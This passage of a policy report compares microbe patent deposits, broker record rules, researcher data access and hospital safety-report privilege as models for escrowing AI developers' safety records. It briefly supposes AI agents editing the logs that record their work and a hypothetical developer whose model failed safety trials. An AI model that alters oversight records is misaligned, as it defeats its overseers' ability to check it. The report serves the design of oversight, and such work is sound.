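National laws determine when outsiders may have a sample, because most countries at the treaty conference did not want to change their patent laws. The European Patent Office's Rule 33 opens deposits to anyone once the office publishes the application, normally 18 months after filing and often years before it decides whether to grant a patent. The requester must promise to use the sample only for experiments and not to pass it on. Rule 32 lets an applicant restrict access further, so that samples go only to an independent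 expert whom the requester nominates.

| Stage of the application | Normal European rule | If the applicant chose the expert option |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Only people entitled to inspect the application file | Only an expert nominated by one of those people |
| From publication to grant | Anyone | Only an expert |
| After grant | Anyone | Anyone |
| If the application fails | Anyone | Only an expert until 20 years after filing, then anyone |

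The expert option began as a compromise. At a conference in Munich in 1973, France proposed keeping samples closed until the patent was granted, while West Germany argued that the public could not understand the invention without them. France lost by nine votes to six. An informal group of patent experts from the biotechnology industry proposed the expert option in 1977, and the European Patent Office adopted it in 1980. Henderson wrote in 2002 that Japanese law generally kept samples closed until the patent was granted, with exceptions for people such as those the applicant had accused of infringement.

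The argument for restricting access is that a living sample multiplies, so a competitor who has one can start production as well as study it. The inventor cannot stop them in court before the patent is granted, and if the application fails, the inventor has lost both the patent and the secret. A competitor could also take the sample to a country where the inventor has no patent. Competitors must promise not to do these things, but an inventor would struggle to find out whether a rival had broken that promise inside its own laboratory.

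Henderson advised the United States against adopting the option. She argued that a requester would have to pay for an expert whose work it could not control, and who might be slower than a company racing to finish its own research. She thought inventors would gain only slightly more security, since experts can be dishonest too. The restriction is also temporary. *Biological deposits under the Budapest Treaty 1977*, by the patent attorneys Mewburn Ellis, notes that competitors can request the sample themselves after the patent is granted.

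The protection an expert adds depends largely on who chooses the expert. Until 2017 the expert had to be on the patent office's list or have the applicant's approval. The European Patent Office (2017) abolished both conditions to make samples easier to get. Anyone can now serve by signing a declaration of independence, which the office doesn't check unless it has serious doubts. A companion decision by the European Patent Office (2017) requires experts to have relevant experience, do the work themselves as far as possible and keep the sample away from others. But the requester picks the experts and presumably pays them. I think Henderson is right that the extra protection is small for microbes, and the reform has probably made it smaller.

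The expert option would suit AI records better than it suits microbes. A biotechnology company wants to work with the organism, so an expert's report is a poor substitute. An investigator of Larkfield, the invented developer, mainly wants answers, such as whether the model failed 13 trials out of 40. An expert could read the transcripts and answer without giving anyone instructions for growing a virus. Since each requester nominates its own expert, a second requester's expert could also check the first's reading of the same deposit. Europe's requirement that experts declare their independence would be too weak for this, and giving the developer a veto would be worse. The certifying body could keep a list of approved experts, provided it was long enough to give requesters a real choice.

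### What would carry over to AI records

The treaty's main lesson for cross-border escrow is that countries can agree on how to hold a deposit without agreeing on when to open it. An AI developer could make one deposit that satisfied California, New York and the European Union, while each kept its own rules on access. Such an agreement would also be easier to negotiate than a shared law on AI incidents.

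The division is safer for microbes than for AI records, however, because the patent office has usually published the application by the time a sample becomes available to the public, so little remains secret. AI records might stay confidential for decades, and if every member country could open them under its own law, they would be only as secret as the most permissive country allowed. Members would probably insist that the developer's home country approve any release abroad, and that country might withhold approval to protect its own company.

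Trust would also be harder to establish. Under the Budapest Treaty, the United States accepts deposits in Russia and China on those governments' assurances. If a Chinese laboratory is careless, the inventor who chose it suffers most. A government that secretly copied an AI developer's weights from an escrow agent could gain a great deal, so an AI treaty would need inspections by outsiders. Letting developers choose their depositary would also be riskier, because a developer might deliberately choose a careless one. Under the Budapest Treaty, countries should restrict the movement of deposits only when necessary to protect national security, health or the environment. Governments could easily use the same exception to keep all frontier model weights at home.

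The largest difference is that inventors make deposits to get a patent. They comply without inspectors because they can lose the patent if a deposit is missing or defective. They also agree to release while they are still seeking the patent. An applicant who submits the details of a deposit to the European Patent Office gives "unreserved and irrevocable consent" to making it available. Henderson describes a case in which a company had deposited a microbe with a recognized American institution, but not under the treaty's terms, and could have approved any request for a sample itself. The office's appeal board ruled the deposit inadequate because the consent rule was meant to make the depositor's permission unnecessary, but it excused the company because the rules had been unclear.

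An AI developer may gain nothing from depositing its records and could lose a lawsuit because of them. Legislators could offer lower penalties after an accident, or a presumption in court that records matching the deposit are genuine, and require irrevocable consent to release in return. But this deal would be optional, as a patent is. An inventor who values secrecy more than the patent can abandon the application before publication and keep the organism private. After publication it is too late, according to Mondaq's *Biological deposits*. Developers with the most damaging records would have the same reason to decline a modest benefit. Permission to sell the model at all might be the only benefit large enough to persuade them to deposit.

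## Brokers' electronic records: a third party able to open them for the regulator

Securities brokers in the United States must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to do business, and registered brokers must keep a long list of records and show them to inspectors. From 1997 until 2023, a broker that kept any of these records only electronically also had to name an outsider who could retrieve them if the broker did not. The outsider needed access but did not have to hold a copy, which made the arrangement much cheaper than escrow. Brokers may now name one of their own executives instead.

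### What a broker must keep

Under the SEC's Rule 17a-4, a broker must keep its daily record of trades for six years and its business communications, including internal memos, for three. It must keep its minute books for as long as the firm or any successor exists (*Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, Code of Federal Regulations). California's SB 53, by contrast, does not cover AI developers' emails.

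A firm that stops being a broker must still keep its old records for the rest of the required period. The FRONTIER Act needs a similar clause for verifiers that lose their licenses. A broker also breaks the rule if it cannot produce a record because someone has lost or overwritten it, as the SEC (2022) explained when it amended the rule.

### The outsider's promise

The SEC (1997) created the third-party requirement when it amended the rule to allow electronic storage. Brokers were then moving their files from paper and microfilm to optical disks, and an inspector who obtained a disk might be unable to read it. The SEC was concerned about brokers that had closed, brokers that refused to cooperate with an investigation, and disks that had not been indexed properly.

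The SEC adopted two safeguards. First, the broker had to keep the technical information needed to read its disks and supply it on request, or place that information in escrow. The escrow agent would hold file formats, source code and instructions, but not the records themselves. Second, the broker had to find a third party able to download the records. The industry's trade association objected that the safeguards duplicated each other, and the SEC replied that the third party was a backup.

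The third party signed a promise, which the broker filed with the self-regulatory body that examined it. For most brokers today that body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Under the current wording, the promise works like this:

1. The SEC, a self-regulatory body to which the broker belongs or a state securities regulator asks the broker for a record.
2. The broker fails to download it in a readable form.
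3. The regulator gives the broker reasonable notice and turns to the third party.
4. The third party takes reasonable steps to download the record, both in a form that a person can read and in a common electronic format.

These regulators may inspect a broker's records at any time, so nobody has to decide whether an incident was serious enough to justify opening the files. The promise also doesn't mention a court order. This avoids the kind of dispute over release conditions that could stall California's voting-machine scheme.

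The rule defines a "designated third party" as someone unaffiliated with the broker who has access to the records and the ability to provide them. It requires no license, examination or trial retrieval to test that ability. If a third party's password stopped working in March, the broker would be in breach of the rule, but the regulator might not find out until it needed a record in November. ICANN's escrow agents, which check every deposit, would discover a similar fault much sooner.

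Some third parties did check for themselves. 17a-4, LLC, which provides the service, told the SEC that its "real value" lay in regular meetings with clients' compliance and technology staff about how they kept their records and who could access them. But the company had an interest in keeping the requirement, and meetings can't replace retrieving a few records chosen at random.

According to *The Final Frontier of SEC Rule 17a-4(f)*, regulators were originally meant to hand the third party a disk, which it would read on its own equipment without entering the broker's systems. Brokers then moved from portable disks to hard drives, so a third party now typically needs access to the broker's own network. That access makes the third party more dangerous to the broker, and also less independent of it, because the broker can presumably close the third party's account.

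### An executive in place of the outsider

In 2021 the SEC proposed to drop the third-party requirement and have a senior officer of the broker sign the promise instead. It cited complaints that the requirement was outdated and that outside access "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats". The complaints came from an earlier debate about security-based swap dealers (firms that deal in certain derivatives), which the SEC had exempted from the requirement at that time.

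The SEC still wanted a backup way to open the records. Encryption and passwords can make them unreachable without help from someone who knows the system, and regulators may need a failing broker's records quickly to protect customers' money.

Several commenters defended the use of a third party. NCC Group, the escrow provider that once held registrars' data for ICANN, argued that brokers have a clear incentive to cooperate if the regulator can get the records another way. NCC sells such services. FINRA, which does not, raised a similar concern, pointing out that if a broker refused to hand over records during an investigation, FINRA could get them directly from the third party.

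In the final rule, the SEC let each broker choose whether a third party or a "designated executive officer" from its senior management would promise to open its records for the regulator. The officer may appoint up to two employees as stand-ins and up to three specialists who know the systems, but remains responsible for keeping that promise. The SEC considered requiring a second executive with independent access, in case the first was unable or unwilling to help, but decided that the stand-ins and specialists were enough.

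An executive is a good backup when a broker is unable to produce its records, for example because the only employee who knew the password has left, but a much worse one when the broker is unwilling. The executive works for the company that is refusing, and the stand-ins must report to the executive, directly or indirectly. A signed personal promise may make some executives braver, and the SEC acknowledged that executives might demand higher pay and more insurance for the added liability. But a firm that expected to obstruct an investigation could choose a loyal executive over an outsider.

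The SEC also gave FINRA and other examining bodies the same rights to brokers' records as its own staff. This does little to answer FINRA's concern about a broker that has chosen an executive instead of a third party to provide access, since FINRA would have a clear right to ask for the records but no outsider who could open them.

The 2022 amendments abolished the escrow option. The SEC said that the option assumed brokers used media such as optical disks, and that leaving the information with an escrow agent could create a cybersecurity risk. No one, including NCC, commented on the proposal to remove it. The option covered technical instructions that brokers could supply themselves, so the SEC's decision is weak evidence against an escrow of records that a company might destroy.

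### Unalterable storage and audit trails

Until the amendments, brokers had to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as "write once, read many" (WORM). They may now use a system that allows changes, provided the system can recreate the original of any record that someone modifies or deletes. The system must log every change, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it.

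The SEC made this change because many brokers were running two systems. They did their daily work on one and copied records to a WORM system only to satisfy the rule. SEC staff usually asked for records from the working system, which was easier to search, and asked for the WORM copy when they suspected that someone had altered a record.

An escrow of AI developers' records would probably be used in a similar way. Auditors would do most of their reading on the company's own systems, and an investigator would open the deposit mainly to check whether the records on those systems were still accurate. The number of requests to open a deposit would therefore be a poor measure of its value.

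Trade associations wanted a looser standard, under which brokers would need only "appropriate systems and controls" to keep records authentic and reliable. The SEC refused because it wanted a specific, testable result. An inspector can change a sample record and check whether the system can restore the original, but experts could disagree about whether a firm's controls are appropriate.

Two details of the audit-trail option would need to change for AI developers. First, it covers only the final records that the rule requires, and the SEC removed a reference to "interim iterations" to make this clear. Suppose a safety team writes in a draft that a model is too dangerous to release, then omits that sentence from the final version the next day. The audit trail would not have to preserve the draft. At a broker, the draft might survive anyway if somebody emailed it, because the rule separately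 covers internal communications.

Second, the SEC added "if applicable" to the duty to identify who changed a record, after a commenter pointed out that software often makes the change. AI agents now do much of the work inside AI companies. A rule for these companies should require the log to identify the agent and the person who started it, and to be stored where the agent cannot edit it.

### What the safeguards cost

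The SEC's estimates suggest that the third party accounted for a very small part of the expense of electronic record-keeping. Large brokers here are those with assets of at least $10 million.

| | To set up | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| WORM system, large broker | $10 million | $1.2 million |
| Audit-trail system, large broker | $1 million | $120,000 |
| Audit-trail system, small broker | $100,000 | $12,000 |
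| Fee for an outside third party | No separate estimate | Under $5,000 |
| Staff time for the signed promise, whoever signs it | $497 | $497 |

The cost figures for WORM systems may be too high, because they came from the trade associations that had petitioned the SEC to drop the requirement. But even a tenth of the reported cost of running one would be at least 24 times the third party's fee, so brokers who objected to the third party were probably worried much more about security than money.

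A fee of under $5,000 also pays for little work. A third party for an AI developer would cost far more, because it would have to understand record systems that change every few months and regularly prove that it could still retrieve files from them.

### Companies that hold records they cannot read

Brokers also store records on other companies' computers. In the 1970s the SEC found that some record-keeping companies would not hand over a broker's files because the broker had not paid its bills. Since 1977 the SEC has required anyone holding a broker's records to promise to let the agency examine them and to supply copies.

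Cloud companies replied that they could not keep this promise, because brokers often encrypt their files and control who can open them. In 2022, the SEC wrote a weaker promise for them. If the broker can reach its records without the cloud company's help, the cloud company need only promise to assist regulators "within its ability" and not to obstruct them. It must promise the same to a trustee winding up a failed broker. The SEC expected five cloud companies to sign 510 of these promises.

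Such a cloud company stores the broker's files but cannot open them, while the third party can open them but does not store them. If a broker failed and nobody could find its encryption keys, the files would survive but be unreadable. Regulators would need the cloud company to keep the files and somebody else to open them. An escrow agent could do both jobs, though an AI developer might prefer to split them so that no single outsider could read its secrets.

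The SEC also said that a contract allowing a cloud company to withhold or delete records over unpaid bills is inconsistent with the rule. A cloud company that deletes records too early may be liable for aiding the broker's violation. AI laws could easily copy this. A bankrupt developer will probably stop paying for storage, and its old test transcripts could disappear just as creditors or investigators start to look for them.

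### Two explanations for the change

One explanation is that outside access added risk and was rarely used. Every outsider with a password is another person a thief can trick or bribe, and one company serving hundreds of brokers would be an attractive target. But in explaining the change, the SEC cited no leak through a third party and gave no figure for how often regulators had called on one. NCC's argument also implies that a third party could be useful without ever opening the records, if brokers cooperated because they knew that refusing was pointless.

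The other explanation is that brokers are so closely supervised that the third party was no longer needed. Inspectors can arrive at any time, they know which records every broker must have, and a broker needs its registration to stay in business. The SEC did not give this as its reason, but it better explains why the risk of making the third party optional was tolerable. The SEC clearly did not think supervision made every backup unnecessary, because the same amendments extended the signed promise to swap dealers that had previously been exempt. In July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still required the promise and let firms choose who signs it.

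AI developers face the same security problem as brokers but not the same supervision. They need no license to operate, and no inspector has a standard list of the records each should have. A regulator could therefore rely less on an executive's promise to open the records at an AI company than at a broker, and would gain more from an outsider's. An outsider would also pose a greater security risk, because a careless connection to a developer's network might expose its model weights as well as its records.

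A developer could reduce that danger by keeping its safety records on a separate system and giving the outsider access only to that system. It would need storage that the developer could not alter, since the rule's "reasonable notice" would otherwise give the developer time to delete the records the regulator had asked for.

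## Company data opened to researchers: clinical trials and online platforms

The outsiders who could open a broker's records did so only for regulators, which already had a right to see them. A university researcher has no such right and may want a company's data for a study the company does not want done. Drug and device makers share clinical-trial data voluntarily through a project at Yale University, while a European law compels the largest online platforms to open their internal data to researchers. The Yale project has approved hundreds of requests, but none had been approved under the European law by September 2026.

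### How the YODA Project decides on a request

The journal article on a company's drug trial mostly gives averages. The company keeps a record for each patient and a much longer report of the study. Other researchers can use the records and report to check the published result or to compare the drug with a rival's.

The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project decides which researchers may use its partner companies' clinical trial data. Its first two partners were the medical device maker Medtronic and Johnson & Johnson, according to *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*. YODA's right to grant or refuse requests comes from its agreements with the companies, according to Data Collaboratives' *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*, so companies join voluntarily.

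Suppose a cardiologist wants to know whether a Johnson & Johnson drug works as well in patients over 75 as in younger ones. Her request would go roughly like this:

1. She chooses from more than 500 trials. New ones become available only after the study has ended and drug regulators have finished any review, according to the data statement in *Niraparib and abiraterone acetate plus prednisone for HRR-deficient metastatic castration-sensitive prostate cancer*, a report of a company trial. YODA also lists trials it cannot share, including some older ones that nobody has digitized.
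2. She submits a research proposal with an analysis plan, discloses her conflicts of interest and watches a training video on the data use agreement.
3. Clinical investigators review the proposal. The National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022) describes a key test as whether the data she wants match the aim of her project. YODA's staff may help her to improve a weak proposal. The company makes a due-diligence check of its own, but Johnson & Johnson states that YODA's reviewers decide independently.
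4. If YODA approves, Johnson & Johnson makes the data accessible, without details that could identify patients. She does not receive a copy. As the Future of Privacy Forum (2023) describes, she logs in to a secure analysis environment and works there.
5. She publishes her results.

YODA had approved 431 requests by January 1, 2025, according to an interview in Clinical Leader (2025). A Yale School of Public Health guide, *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*, lists 215 publications from 166 projects. If those counts date from about the same time, roughly two in five approved projects have led to a publication. Some of the others are probably still under way.

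Refusals seem to be rare. Johnson & Johnson says only that YODA has approved "the majority" of requests for its data. In an early count reported in Applied Clinical Trials' *J&J Propels Data Clinical Trial Data Sharing*, YODA had approved 63 of 73 proposals, six had been closed or withdrawn, and four were still under review. The reviewers may be lenient, or unsuitable applicants may give up before they are refused.

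How long researchers wait for access is less clear. *Amivantamab plus lazertinib in osimertinib-relapsed EGFR-mutant advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, another report of a company trial, gives a median of 15 days for a response to an inquiry. Access to the data must take longer, since the review and the contract come first.

Vivli, a nonprofit platform that opened in 2018, works similarly but brings together trial data from many companies and universities. Contributors can let an independent panel review requests for their data or review the requests themselves. This choice makes it easier for a reluctant company to join, but it also means that a company may judge requests from researchers who want to check its own trials.

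### Article 40 and the platforms' internal data

The European Union's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms and search engines that more than 45 million people in the EU use each month. Under Article 40, researchers can ask these companies directly for public data, such as posts that anyone can read. For internal data, they must apply to a national regulator, known as a Digital Services Coordinator, which can require the company to provide it.

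The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the procedure for requesting internal data. Its examples of what researchers might request include records of what individual users saw, change logs of moderation systems, and results of tests on new features before release. Those test results closely resemble an AI developer's pre-release evaluations.

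To become a "vetted researcher", an applicant must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests relevant to the project and disclose who is funding it. She must promise to publish her results free of charge and show that she can keep the data secure. Her project must need the data and concern a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. She need not live in the EU. Her status covers only the project she applied for.

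The coordinator in the country where the platform has its European base makes the decision. For most large platforms that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. It has 80 working days to decide, and can take longer if it gives reasons.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own application for TikTok data in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid political content on TikTok might have affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They requested data including posts users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for moderators. They applied through the Dutch regulator on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened, and later learned that the Dutch regulator's assessment did not bind the Irish regulator.

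The refusal came on February 19, 2026. The team failed five of the seven criteria, including security, although their security plans followed the standards they had used in successful grant applications. They even failed to prove that they were university researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves, because they treated the application like one for a research grant when it was a legal procedure whose outcome a company could challenge in court.

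### How a platform can object

If the regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets the date and method of access. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, but only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. The regulator then has another 15 days to decide. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers see the data, but not an automatic reason to refuse access.

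A platform that still disagrees can propose mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline to take part and need not accept the outcome. Finding a mediator and completing the mediation can take up to 65 working days after the ruling. A contested request could therefore take about 33 weeks, even if the regulator met every deadline and nobody went to court.

This is slow, but the company cannot block a request merely by disputing it, whereas a California voting-machine maker can block a county's request for its code that way.

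The regulator also decides whether the platform must send researchers the data or let them work on it in a secure processing environment, a locked workspace run by the platform or a third party. The operator must give each researcher a separate login, record who uses the workspace and provide enough computing power for the project. The platform may not impose its own deletion rules or forbid standard analysis software unless the regulator's request includes those restrictions.

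Independent intermediaries have only supporting roles. The regulator may consult experts with no ties to either side, a mediator may try to settle a dispute, and a third party may run the workspace. Unlike YODA, none of them decides who gets the data. They also don't have to hold a copy before a researcher requests it.

SOMAR, a social media archive at the University of Michigan, holds platform data from a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Researchers can use the data only inside the archive's virtual workspace, and applicants must supply ethics-review documents, CVs and a signed agreement on restricted data. SOMAR is the nearest thing to an escrow agent in the field, but it can offer only the data collected for that study, and an investigator might need other data.

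### What has happened since access opened

Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, and their subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features. A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had obtained access, but that the process was improving (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). On September 16, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social-science institute, told a conference in Hamburg that regulators had still not approved any applications, according to Bruns's notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

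This is partly because the scheme is new. The first applicants wrote their proposals before regulators had published much guidance, while YODA has had years to refine its process. Trial data are also easier to share, because every trial has a protocol in which outsiders can see what the company measured. Even so, eleven months without an approval is a poor start, and sending most applications to one national regulator probably made it worse. An AI scheme that relied on a single office could have the same problem, especially after a major incident, when many researchers would apply at once.

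Article 40 now applies to a frontier developer, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The extra duties begin four months after designation, so from December 2026 researchers should be able to request OpenAI's internal data on ChatGPT. They might ask, for example, for tests of how a new version answered questions about elections. A request for the training records of an unreleased model would be much harder to justify, because the designation covers a search service and the research must concern systemic risks in the EU.

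### The person, the question and the results

Deciding whether to open confidential data involves judging three things separately: whether the scientist is trustworthy, whether the proposed study is useful, and whether the results are safe to publish. Even a good study by a trustworthy scientist can produce an unsafe table. If one row describes a single 94-year-old with a rare cancer, her neighbors might recognize her.

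| | YODA | Article 40, internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Is the requester fit? | She discloses conflicts of interest, takes training and accepts a data use agreement | The regulator checks her employer, independence, funding and security |
| Is the question worthwhile? | Clinical investigators review the proposal | The regulator checks that it concerns a systemic risk and needs the data |
| Can the results be released safely? | Patient records stay in the workspace | The regulator can set conditions for each project |

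A scheme could vet a researcher once and accept the result for several years. Article 40 instead ties vetting to a single project, and a researcher comparing several platforms has to apply separately for each one, even though much of the evidence about her employer and computer security would be the same every time.

A gatekeeper that can decide whether a question is worthwhile can use that power to keep out awkward questions. An AI developer might sincerely think that nobody could learn much from its old mistakes, and so might a regulator that had overlooked them. YODA's test of whether the data match the project's aim is safer, because a reviewer can apply it without liking the question.

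The results need checking after the analysis, since nobody can know beforehand what every table will contain. Article 40 nevertheless requires researchers to explain at the start what they will publish and how that fits with data protection. Goanta and Iamnitchi failed this criterion, among others.

The delegated act takes its definition of a secure workspace from an earlier EU law, the Data Governance Act, which lets whoever provides the workspace supervise downloads and exports. If the platform provides it, the platform's staff could check each file before it leaves, see an embarrassing finding before anyone else and find reasons to hold it back. This is a good argument for having an independent operator run the workspace.

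A researcher could safely export the number of failed trials at Larkfield, the invented AI developer, but not the transcripts with instructions for the virus. Larkfield might know better than anyone which lines were dangerous, so an escrow agent could ask for its advice, with a deadline of a few days, but make the decision itself.

### What companies fear

Privacy is the platforms' best argument. When the EU was preparing the rules, platforms said that researchers could not be trusted with such sensitive data. They could point to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. Bruns's notes include the retort that the same platforms regularly sell these data. That is a good answer for public posts, but a weaker one when a researcher wants to know what individual users read. The rejected TikTok application also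 lends the platforms' argument some support, since it suggests that normal university security may not be enough for such data.

Much of YODA's protection for trade secrets comes from delay. It releases a new trial only after regulators have finished with it, when competitors can gain less from the details. Article 40 has no such delay, and researchers may request data from tests of features that a platform is still developing. Researchers who use a secure workspace can't take the data away, but they can still remember how a feature works.

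Companies also fear that someone will search their data for a damaging result, and a researcher can easily find a false one by accident. Testing a harmless drug for a side effect in 20 separate groups of patients, using the usual 5% threshold, gives about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. YODA asks for an analysis plan in advance, so readers can later compare it with the paper. A study presented at the Peer Review Congress (2022) set out to make this comparison for requests involving Johnson & Johnson data. YODA also turns away anyone who wants the data for a lawsuit or for commercial purposes.

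But a reanalysis may be right even if the company dislikes it. Medtronic let Yale commission two university teams to reexamine its trials of a bone-growth product for spinal surgery. In 2013 the teams reported that the product had little or no clinical advantage over an ordinary bone graft, and one team concluded that early journal articles had underreported its harms. A rule against hostile researchers might have blocked this work, but requiring researchers to publish an analysis plan would not have.

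### What researchers complain about

Delay is the best documented complaint, and it affects requests for public data too. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), drawing largely on a European Commission status report, describes opaque vetting, unexplained rejections and waits of weeks or months. The Commission has accepted commitments from AliExpress and fined X over access to public data.

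Delay also costs researchers money. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious circle in which researchers often need data to win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the long process of getting data. This favors large universities with lawyers and security staff. An AI scheme could break the circle by letting researchers apply before they have funding, or by charging developers a fee to cover application costs.

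Another complaint is that the data are too narrow. The law never defines "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by taking the word to mean anonymized, ready-made sets of numbers. On that reading, an AI developer could deny that the minutes of a safety meeting were data. Researchers must also justify exactly what they need, but *Puppets or partners?* (2026) points out that they may not know enough about a platform's internal records to do so.

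The delegated act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller found the first ones superficial. A catalogue does not have to be exhaustive, and researchers may request data it omits, but they have to guess that the data exists. An escrow agent could do better by publishing a list compiled from the files it had received, with the most sensitive entries described in general terms.

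The evidence of company influence is more mixed. Some platforms require researchers who use public data to submit drafts before publication, according to *Platforms' Research API Data Access*. At YODA, Johnson & Johnson spends considerable sums supporting the sharing and carries out the due-diligence check, and either could give it some leverage. Yet the high approval rate suggests that it seldom blocks requests, at least for trials it has agreed to share. It has more influence over which trials are shared.

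### When the company no longer has the data

A platform can also reply that the data do not exist. The delegated act gives this as an example of a reason for changing a request. The regulator may ask the platform to substantiate the claim, but the act does not require platforms to keep data for researchers who have not yet applied. A researcher studying an election could spend eight months getting approval and then learn that the platform had deleted the records in the meantime.

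An escrow agent that took regular copies would prevent this. But keeping users' personal data for years in case somebody wants to study it would be hard to justify under European privacy law, so regular copying suits a developer's own test results much better than its users' conversations.

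## When courts demand confidential records: patient safety reports and ChatGPT logs

Someone suing a company can ask a judge to order it to hand over documents, including ones it has promised to keep secret. If a lawsuit could easily force an escrow agent to break its promise of confidentiality, developers would have good reason to resist depositing their records. In the United States, whether a court orders disclosure depends largely on whether a statute protects the records. One federal law keeps many of the reports that hospitals write about their own mistakes out of court. OpenAI had no such law to rely on when newspapers demanded its users' conversations with ChatGPT.

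### How hospitals report errors in confidence

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimated that preventable medical errors killed as many as 98,000 Americans a year, as Justice Burke recounted in *Daley v. Teruel* (2018). It wanted hospitals to share reports of their errors, but found that the threat of lawsuits discouraged them. Congress responded in 2005 with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, which lets hospitals send reports and analyses to patient safety organizations. These organizations study errors from many hospitals and recommend ways to prevent them. The act makes this material privileged, so courts generally cannot force anyone to disclose it.

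The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps the official list of these organizations. The U.S. Code sets seven criteria for joining it:

- The organization's mission and main activity is to improve patient safety.
- It has qualified staff, including licensed or certified medical professionals.
- It has contracts with more than one hospital or other provider in each two-year period.
- It is not a health insurer or part of one.
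- It discloses its financial and other ties to the providers that report to it.
- It collects reports in a standard form, as far as practical, so that it can compare similar cases.
- It uses the reports to give providers direct feedback.

The Code of Federal Regulations requires every organization to have security measures and to tell a hospital if someone has seen the hospital's reports without permission. An organization that is a unit of a larger body must also store the reports separately from the rest of that body.

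An applicant joins the list by submitting a form certifying that it meets the requirements. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the part of HHS that runs the scheme, provides the form and asks for a new certification every three years. An older HHS guide calls these statements "self-attestations", though the agency may check them at any time. This is light oversight for an organization that holds sensitive files, but it is tolerable because hospitals normally keep their own medical records, so a careless organization is unlikely to lose the only evidence of what happened to a patient. An AI escrow agent, however, might well hold the only surviving copy of a test transcript.

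The rules for organizations that leave the list would suit AI even less. A departing organization must transfer its reports to another organization, return them to the hospitals or, if it cannot return them, destroy them. Returning records to an AI developer under investigation would defeat the purpose of escrow. PolicyRisk's *Patient Safety Org Voluntarily Quits Federal Certification* reports that the Collaborative Healthcare Patient Safety Organization, one of the earliest to join, gave up its listing in March 2026.

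### Which hospital records stay secret

The privilege blocks subpoenas and discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side demands evidence from the other. It applies in federal, state and local proceedings, whether civil, criminal or administrative. A criminal court may use the material only after a judge has read it privately and found that it contains important evidence of a crime and that this evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere.

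The privilege has kept records from a regulator as well as from private plaintiffs. An Illinois agency subpoenaed the pharmacy chain Walgreen for reports of medication errors involving three of its pharmacists. In 2012 a state appeals court let the company withhold the reports because it had written them for its patient safety organization and sent them there. An AI law that copied this privilege word for word would keep records from the investigators whom escrow is supposed to help.

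The main limit on the privilege is for records that a hospital has to make anyway. In May 2022, Marietta Jones fell in a Kentucky hospital and broke her hip. Her illness had left her confused, and she didn't remember the fall. The hospital had an 8-page incident report from the same day and a 40-page root cause analysis, and it refused to give her either. In *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen* (Bisig, 2025), the Kentucky Supreme Court held that Jones could have the incident report but no part of the analysis, not even the passages that only described her fall.

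The difference was that a Kentucky regulation requires hospitals to track incidents. The 2005 act does not protect original records or information that a hospital collects separately from its confidential reporting system, and HHS reads this to mean that anything a hospital must record under another law is unprotected. Sending a copy of such material to a patient safety organization does not make it protected.

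HHS had found some hospitals trying to get around this limit by keeping their legally required records only in the confidential system and then refusing to disclose them. Others put a duplicate there and destroyed the original. Under the test Justice Keller (2016) set for Kentucky courts in *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse*, the judge leaves the confidential system alone if the hospital proves that it has met its state duties. If the hospital can't prove this, the judge may look inside and release whatever a state-mandated report would normally contain. An AI escrow law could use the same test to stop developers from hiding required records in a deposit.

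In the Illinois case that Burke decided, no other law required the records. Terri Daley sued a hospital over its treatment of a patient's blood sugar and argued that the medical records contained almost nothing about seven important hours. The hospital's lawyer swore that the hospital had written three internal reports solely for its patient safety organization. An Illinois law required hospitals to report serious events through a system due by January 2008, but the state still had not put the system into operation in June 2018. The hospital therefore had no duty under that law to report the event, and the court kept all three reports secret.

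Florida's constitution gives patients much more access. In 2004, over 80% of voters approved an amendment that lets patients see records of "any adverse medical incident". Justice Pariente (2017) ruled in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc.* that the federal privilege did not cover incident reports that Florida law required hospitals to create and maintain. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*.

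Later courts have read that decision narrowly. In *Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc. v. Wiles*, Judge Nordby (2022) found a hospital's safety report privileged because the hospital had sent it to its patient safety organization and did not have to file it with the state. Judge Brasher (2024) went further for the federal appeals court that covers Florida, ruling in *In re BayCare Medical Group, Inc.* that a document does not lose protection just because a hospital also uses it for other internal purposes. BayCare had met its state duties with separate documents, and the trial judge then found its files privileged, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024).

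Courts are still settling how far the privilege for patient safety reports extends. A Pennsylvania court upheld the privilege in 2025, according to National Law Review, but New York's first appellate ruling on it ordered disclosure, according to Wilson Elser's *The New York Appellate Division's First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection* (2026). A company deciding what to write down would want more certainty than these rulings provide.

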